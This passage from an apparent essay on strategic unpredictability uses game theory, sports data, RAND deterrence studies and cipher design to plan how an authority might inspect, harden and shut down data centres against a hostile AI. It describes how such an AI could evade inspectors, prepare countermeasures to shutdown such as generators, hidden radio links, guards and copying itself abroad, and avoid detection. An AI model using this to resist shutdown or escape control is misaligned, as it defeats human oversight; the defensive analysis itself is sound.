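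Shannon's machine needed only a few bits of memory for each situation, so a modern AI would presumably find subtler patterns in an official's choices. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019) describes a program that keeps updating a model of how its human opponent thinks. None of these programs can gain an advantage over a player who tosses a fair coin each time.

With training, people can get better at producing random sequences. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer gave people repeated feedback on statistical tests of their sequences, and they learned to pass those tests. But dice require no training, and a sequence that passes one set of tests can still contain a pattern that another set would find.

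### What professional athletes do

Athletes have strong reasons to be unpredictable and plenty of practice. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in European football in 2003. A kicker tends to be better at shooting to one side, and the goalkeeper usually has to dive before seeing where the ball will go. The percentage of kicks that scored depended on both choices:

| | Goalkeeper dives to the weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the stronger side |
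|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kick to the stronger side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

"Weaker" and "stronger" here refer to the kicker's sides. With these numbers, minimax kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5 percent of the time, and they chose it 40.0 percent of the time. Goalkeepers should dive to that side 42.0 percent of the time, and they did so 42.3 percent of the time. Palacios-Huerta also looked at 42 players with at least 30 penalties each and found that their choices generally did not depend on their earlier ones. Players often wait weeks between penalties, which may make it easier to avoid a pattern.

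In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied ten tennis matches between leading players, grouping the serves by server and side of the court. If a player mixes well, serves to the left and right should win equally often. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 groups, fewer than expected by chance. But the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, as Bakan's students had with their choices. A later study by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders covered nearly half a million serves in over 3,000 matches. Men's results fitted the theory very closely, women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

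American football teams do worse. In 2009 Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt analysed 125,000 decisions about whether to run or pass. Teams passed too rarely and switched too often between running and passing, so each choice depended partly on the previous one. Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these errors could win a team more than half an extra game per season. They found similar errors in over three million baseball pitches, and argued that earlier studies had often been too small to detect them. The football estimate depends on measuring the value of each play correctly, which is hard because a coach may also choose to run to use up the clock.

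Professionals can therefore learn from long experience how often to make each choice, though the order of their choices is less reliably random. An institution planning for a rare emergency doesn't have that experience, so it has even more reason to use a mechanical draw.

### When the draw leaks or has too little to work with

Preparations can reveal a choice even when it was made at random. *In Plane Sight*, a 2006 report by the House Judiciary Committee, criticized rules that required American air marshals to follow a dress code that made them stand out from holiday travellers, and often to board before other passengers. Someone in the departure lounge could have spotted them even if the service had randomized their flights well.

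A defender can detect this failure by showing an outsider everything visible shortly before a patrol and asking where it will go. If the outsider does better than the published odds allow, information about the choice is leaking. Making the random choice later helps, as does making the same preparations for every option, but both take money and effort. HSToday's *GAO* reports that air marshals get between 72 hours and one hour of notice for some flights, and that they suffer from unpredictable schedules and lack of sleep.

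A random schedule also can't make up for having too few patrols. Jain and colleagues calculate that two dog teams assigned to seven terminals for two hours have 2,401 possible schedules. That sounds unpredictable, but an attacker only cares whether a dog is at one terminal at one time. If each team goes to a random terminal every hour, the chance that at least one is at a particular terminal is:

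1 − (6/7)² = 26.5 percent

The attacker avoids the dogs nearly three times out of four without predicting anything. To notice this problem, a defender should calculate the chance of meeting each possible attack instead of counting schedules. More teams would raise that chance. If there are too few alternatives, staff can train for more sites or vary what they do at each one, as the Coast Guard did when it introduced several kinds of patrol activity.

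### When officials or partners can't live with the draw

Fair draws often look wrong. A Coast Guard user complained that PROTECT had not scheduled any patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If each of 24 starting hours is equally likely, the chance that 60 draws miss a given hour is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 7.8 percent, so on average they miss about two of the 24 hours (24 × 0.078 = 1.9), as they did here. An and colleagues had to write a plain-language briefing on probability to keep the users' confidence.

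Officials who reject random draws they dislike create patterns. Suppose the two-site authority refuses to leave its more valuable site unguarded two days in a row. Whenever the team spends a day at the other site, it is certain to be back at the more valuable one the next day, and the AI can then safely act at the site the team has left.

ARMOR allows officers to require or forbid a checkpoint because they may have information the program lacks, such as a tip about a particular road. It warns them when a change conflicts strongly with the computed odds. Jain and colleagues report that officers at the Los Angeles airport chose not to alter its schedules. A defender can check whether staff are departing from the draws by recording every draw, including rejected ones, and comparing the record with what staff did. Removing an unacceptable action before computing the odds is better than rejecting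 it after the draw.

Other organizations may need to know the result to help. If they don't know it, two teams may arrive at one place and none at another, or a patrol may find that nobody has unlocked the gate. Partners can agree on all the options in advance and learn the choice only when they need to act. American air marshals, for example, can fly to another country only if it has already agreed to admit them armed, but that agreement doesn't reveal which flight they will take. Navies have long handled the problem with sealed orders that a captain opens at sea.

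Flexible instructions help too. The dog handlers in Los Angeles disliked ARMOR's first schedules, which prescribed their movements in detail, and responded better when the program set only their broad assignments. But handlers who fill in the details by habit can reintroduce a pattern, so the record should include what they did as well as what the program assigned.

### Law and accountability

The law limits what public bodies can randomize. American law requires air marshals on every flight the government judges to be a high security risk. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police may not stop individual drivers to check their papers without a reason for suspicion, but indicated that stopping every car at a roadblock could be acceptable.

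The Court objected mainly to officers choosing whom to stop at their own discretion. A year earlier, in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, it had required a warrant for workplace safety inspections when the owner does not consent, but said that a general plan based on neutral criteria could justify the warrant without specific evidence against the business. A documented random draw may therefore be easier to defend than an inspector's hunch. Unequal odds still need a reason, and two firms that pose the same risk have a strong claim to the same chance of inspection, even if only one is visited.

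Accountability is difficult when nobody can tell a random choice from a malicious one. In 2022 the press reported that the US tax agency had selected James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had attacked, for a type of intensive audit whose targets are supposed to be chosen at random. An average taxpayer's chance of selection was well under one in 10,000 a year. The Treasury's inspector general later reported that the selections were random, but by then the coincidence had caused a political scandal.

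GAO found that the air marshal service kept no record of why it chose particular international destinations, so nobody could effectively oversee those decisions. When an agency chooses at random, saving the odds, the seed and the result would let a court or inspector repeat the draw afterwards. Officials have to keep the seed secret until the patrol and any later ones drawn from the same seed are over.

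### A decision made only once

If the AI acts every day, an authority that uses the 0.625 mix for 100 days can expect its average loss to be within about one unit of 3.75. An authority that draws only once may lose 10, with no later days to bring the average down.

A single draw still protects against prediction. Game theory accounts for the worry about large losses through the numbers in the table, which should measure how bad each outcome is, including how much worse one disaster is than several small losses. If the authority decides that the loss at the first site is twice as bad as it first estimated, it should enter 20 instead of 10. Under the formula for the best mix, it would then guard that site 77 percent of the time (20/26).

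This answer is reliable only if the numbers are, and officials may not discover how they feel about a disaster until the draw has produced one. It helps to ask them beforehand whether they would carry out each possible result and defend it publicly if it went badly. If they would refuse one, that action doesn't belong in the mix. If only one action is left, the defender has a fixed plan and should assume that a capable opponent can predict it.

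## Choosing plans that survive being predicted

Predicting a fixed plan doesn't necessarily defeat it. In the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, neither commander could have gained by learning the other's plan, if both chose sensibly. A defender who isn't in that position can sometimes move towards it by limiting what the opponent can gain or by preparing more responses than the opponent can counter.

### Hardening the targets

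Hardening a target means reducing the damage that a successful attack can do there. The two-site authority would lose 10 from an attack on the first data centre when it is unguarded and 6 from an attack on the second. With the best mixed strategy, it loses 3.75 on average. Suppose it cuts both losses to 3, perhaps by disconnecting the most dangerous equipment from the network. It then sends its team to the first site every day and announces this on its website. The AI acts at the second site and the authority loses 3, so a plan that the AI can predict perfectly now does better than the best mixed strategy did before the hardening.

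| | Always guard the first site | Best mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 6 | 3.75 |
| Only the second site hardened | 3 | 2.31 |
| Both sites hardened | 3 | 1.5 |

If the authority always guards the first site, it gets the same result by hardening only the second. Hardening the first site as well keeps the loss to at most 3 even if the AI finds a way past the inspectors, which is a real possibility when the AI may be more capable than they are.

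Randomizing still helps after the sites are hardened, and errors in the randomizing do less harm. Without hardening, an AI that could guess every draw of the original mix would gain 7.5 on average. With both sites hardened, it could gain no more than 3.

These figures leave out the cost of hardening. The hardened fixed plan saves 0.75 a day compared with the original mix, so it isn't worth adopting if hardening costs more than that. Hardening also protects only the sites the authority has thought of.

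Some researchers at RAND recommend a similar approach for national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) discuss a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

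### RAND's study of unpredictability

The 2018 US National Defense Strategy suggested that the armed forces could deter attacks better by becoming more "operationally unpredictable". Some policymakers believed that potential adversaries could already anticipate where, when and how US forces would operate. The Army asked RAND how the United States could become less predictable, and whether this would discourage attacks on its allies. RAND's *Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?* summarises the resulting 2021 study.

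The study defines operational unpredictability as an adversary's uncertainty about how the United States would fight. The adversary must believe that US forces have several ways of achieving an objective, such as stopping an amphibious landing, and be unsure which one they will choose. An adversary who knows of only one workable option will therefore not be uncertain, however well US forces keep their plans secret.

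RAND assessed four approaches and rated how likely each was to improve deterrence:

| Approach | Intended effect | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy forces at irregular times and places | The adversary doesn't know which forces will be available, so it delays or commits more of its own | Low | Low |
| Demonstrate capabilities that allow more ways of fighting | The adversary has to pay for several countermeasures or leave some options uncovered | Moderate | Moderate |
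| Bluff about having such capabilities | The same, at lower cost | Moderate | Low |
| Regularly reveal covert capabilities | The adversary doubts that it knows everything the United States can do | Low | Low |

Irregular deployments would have to involve large forces to make a difference, and RAND thought Russia and China could probably predict large movements. Regularly unveiling secret weapons would require major changes to how the United States develops them, and both countries would probably detect the important programmes beforehand. Small changes to exercises and deployments would be cheap but have little effect.

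RAND judged new ways of fighting to be the most promising approach, and concluded that the measures "do not have to be hidden, and in some cases need to be public". An adversary may not plan for a capability it has never seen. Publicised exercises and investments make new ways of fighting believable.

The ratings are judgments rather than experimental results. RAND had only limited public information about Russian and Chinese intelligence, how the two countries predict US operations, and how they decide to use force. It recommended collecting more intelligence on all three and comparing unpredictability with other ways of deterring an attack.

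No one has made a similar assessment for a hostile AI, but the reasons for the low ratings would probably apply at least as strongly, because an AI that is good at inference would also notice large movements and secret programmes. The case for demonstrating more options doesn't weaken as the opponent gets better at inference, because the defender wants the opponent to know about those options.

### How known options raise the opponent's costs

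Suppose the authority could stop a hostile AI in a data centre by cutting the power, cutting the network connection, or sending people to remove the hardware. The AI could prepare for a power cut by buying a generator for 4 units, for a network cut by setting up a hidden radio link for 3, and for the removal of the hardware by hiring guards for 5. If the authority could only cut the power, the AI would need to spend 4. It has to spend 12 to be safe against all three responses, even though it knows exactly what they are.

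This works only if the responses require different countermeasures, as RAND stipulates. If the AI can place a working copy of itself in a foreign data centre for 6, that one step defeats all three responses at half the cost. The opponent's cost is therefore that of the cheapest set of countermeasures that covers every option. Adding a way to find and shut down copies elsewhere would raise that cost, but adding a fourth way to disable the same building would not.

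Prediction can undo the advantage of having several options. If the AI learns that the authority only ever cuts the power, it can buy a generator and ignore the other options. The authority could prevent this by choosing at random, or by following a rule that depends on what the AI has done. For example, it could cut the power if the AI has no generator, cut the network if the AI has a generator but no radio link, and remove the hardware if the AI has both. Even if the authority published the full rule, the AI would still need a countermeasure to each of the three actions.

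To use such a rule, officials must either see the AI's preparations or try the responses one after another. Trying them in turn is dangerous if the AI can do something irreversible between the first attempt and the second.

### If the AI prepares for everything

A very capable AI might prepare for every option. A human general staff has a limited number of planners, but an AI running many copies of itself could work on thousands of contingencies in parallel. This would remove one difficulty of facing a wide range of options, the effort of thinking them all through.

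An AI also needs resources to carry out its countermeasures. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes RAND research on warfare when human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck. In one of its examples, a swarm of 950 cheap drones defeats individually better ones. Similarly, an AI that can plan without limit still needs generators, radios and people willing to guard a building. It has to pay for them and wait for them to arrive. These limits are much looser if it has already acquired money and human allies, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

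The AI also has to avoid being caught while preparing. If each preparation has an independent 10 percent chance of attracting attention, five preparations have a 41 percent chance of exposing the AI (1 − 0.9⁵) and twenty have an 88 percent chance. A careful AI would choose the least visible countermeasures, which might make exposure much less likely. Some preparations also conflict, as when the AI wants to look harmless but needs armed guards.

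Finally, the AI needs a complete list of the defender's options. Public evidence has often revealed these, so a defender shouldn't count on having an option the AI has missed.

The protection from having a wide range of options therefore depends on the countermeasures. It is considerable if the AI needs equipment and people in particular places. If the AI can defeat every option with software that it can write and copy quickly, working in parallel may remove almost all of the extra difficulty of preparing for many options.

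### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have planned for well-informed opponents since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. One practical reason, according to *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, is that cipher systems inevitably fall into enemy hands through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. Reverse engineering, which means working out a design by studying the product, is similar to inferring a plan without a leak.

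An institution's doctrine, options and odds correspond to the cipher system, and the draw corresponds to the key. The two-site authority follows the principle if it keeps only the draw secret.

The comparison with a cipher fails because the authority's draw is much easier to guess than a key. A modern cipher might use a 128-bit key, which an opponent has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing. The authority's draw has a min-entropy of less than one bit, because an AI that always guesses the first site is right 62.5 percent of the time. A cipher can get nearly all its security from its key, but an institution with only a few options also needs defences that work when the opponent guesses correctly.

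Institutions also find it harder to repair and test their plans. After a leak, the authority can make a new draw in seconds, but it can't replace its legal powers or the wiring of a data centre that quickly. Cryptographers trust a cipher partly because many experts have tried and failed to break it. A government can ask outsiders to look for flaws in its shutdown plan, but nobody can rehearse against a real takeover attempt. Publishing the plan might therefore help a hostile AI more than it helps the government.

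Kerckhoffs's principle requires a plan that would still work if the opponent knew it, but the defender can keep that plan secret. CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, points out that secrecy increases the work an attacker has to do. Secrecy may also expose attackers, since they have to probe the system to learn how it works. The extra work may not slow down an AI that thinks quickly and with little compute, but the defender could still detect its probing.

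A defender can test a plan by giving a team of outsiders everything except the random draws and asking them to defeat it. If they succeed only after reading one particular page, the plan depends on that page staying secret.

### Declaring the response in advance

Deterrence takes the opposite approach to secrecy, since a threat can't discourage anyone who hasn't heard of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project. The sabotage would start with covert action or cyberattacks and, if necessary, extend to destroying data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and recommends that states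 explain in advance how they would escalate.

These threats target governments, while the takeover argument is about an AI. But the defender's plan is largely public in both cases, so the dispute over MAIM is a useful test of whether announced responses can work.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a known threat can be useful even if nobody carries it out. A rival determined to go ahead has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. Extra options raise an opponent's costs in the same way.

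MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's views, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can detect a crossing.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
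5. The rival believes it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

According to the essay, the red line is the main weakness. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line, but automation increases gradually, so a rival could approach it in small steps. By the time the line was clearly crossed, little time might remain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. According to the MIRI essay, this is circular, because a state needs information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

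Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved version of a model and continue training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Threatening broader retaliation would give the rival more to lose, but it would also make war much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence because, as with the air marshals, nobody knows how many attacks the threat prevented.

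Red lines are harder to use against an AI that predicts well, because it can go right up to a clear line and may use the defender's incentives to infer roughly where a vague one is. A red line therefore works against such an AI only if the defender can tolerate everything just short of it. The MIRI essay recommends earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating computing power in data centres, though these would delay some benefits of AI.

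In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that these dynamics will restrain the United States. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China will then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The three estimates are personal judgments, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding out which step people disagree about.

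Hardening creates a dilemma, because MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that fears its own AI has a related problem, since it may be unable to shut down a data centre that foreign saboteurs can't disable. Hardening what a hostile AI might attack, such as the power grid, makes more sense than hardening the computers it runs on.

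A hostile AI may also not respond to threats at all. If it doesn't, threatening to punish it achieves nothing, but a response that physically prevents the AI from acting still works.

### Deception

A defender could also try to make the AI predict the wrong thing. Suppose the two-site authority has one team but claims to have two. An AI that believes this expects to gain nothing at either site and stays away. If there is a 40 percent chance that the AI believes the claim, and the authority keeps using its best mix, the average loss falls from 3.75 to 2.25.

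RAND's different ratings for Russia and China suggest when such a bluff might work. Analysts in both countries are used to military deception, but RAND thought a sophisticated effort might succeed against Russia, which tends to overestimate American capabilities. It thought China was more likely to check a claim against information from the US government and its allies. An AI that could read everything would be well placed to make such checks, and might notice that the published accounts show no salaries, vehicles or hotel rooms for a second inspection team.

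Real activity is harder to expose as a deception. Egypt really did hold exercises before the 1973 war, so checking whether the troops were at the canal would not have revealed the plan. But the defender has to pay for the exercises.

The evidence on fooling AI is limited. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* judged in 2021 that AI was better than humans at finding objects hidden in clutter, but that people could fool it in various ways. That judgment concerned the machine learning of the time, and newer systems may be harder to fool. Military analysts still favor deception, however. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, lists it among the approaches the US military should use AI to support.

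Bluffing violates Kerckhoffs's principle, because the whole benefit disappears once the AI knows the truth. It can also weaken other defences. After detecting one false claim, the AI has more reason to doubt the next announcement, even if the authority really has hired a second team. A public bluff also misleads parliament, allies and the authority's own staff. Bluffing is safer as an addition to a plan that would work without it.

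### What unpredictability costs

Unpredictability can confuse a defender's own side too. RAND warned that it could reduce the readiness of US forces and make their preferred options less effective. It could also make Russia and China feel more threatened. War on the Rocks' *What to Expect When You Don't Want Your Adversaries to Know What to Expect*, which supports a less predictable force, says the gains can't come at the expense of allies' confidence in American reliability and judgment.

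Leaders who cultivate a reputation for unpredictability are an extreme case. President Nixon believed that if adversaries thought him irrational, they would take seriously even threats that a sane leader seemed unlikely to carry out. He called this the madman theory. McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) tested it with new data and concluded that a reputation for madness may be counterproductive.

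Later work is slightly more favourable. *Madman or Mad Genius* reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. The results suggest that the strategy has some use, though survey answers may not match what governments do in a crisis.

Some of the benefit may not come from unpredictability. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) distinguishes between leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally and leaders who seem not to weigh consequences. A leader of the first kind could be quite easy to predict. If everyone knows that a president would accept enormous losses to keep one province, a threat to fight for it is credible because others can predict that the president would carry it out.

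The main diplomatic drawback is that promises become harder to believe. *Crazy Like a Fox? Evaluating the Limits of the Madman Theory* argues that a reputation for madness makes threats more believable but promises of peace less believable, especially when the reputation is very strong. An opponent who expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to give way. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), describes President Trump repeatedly announcing that peace with Iran was near and then resuming military action. Iranian leaders who had seen this several times would have reason to doubt the next offer.

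The same problem could arise with an AI that does respond to incentives. Suppose the authority shuts down 90 percent of AI systems that break its rules and 10 percent of those that comply. Complying reduces an AI's risk of shutdown by 80 percentage points. If erratic decisions change these figures to 70 and 40 percent, complying reduces the risk by only 30 points, and the AI has much less reason to obey.

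These drawbacks arise mostly when others can't tell whether a government will act, or why. A random inspection schedule needn't create that uncertainty. The authority can publish its grounds for shutting down an AI, promise its partners never to cut power to a hospital without warning, and keep to both, while randomising only which data centre its inspectors visit on a given day.
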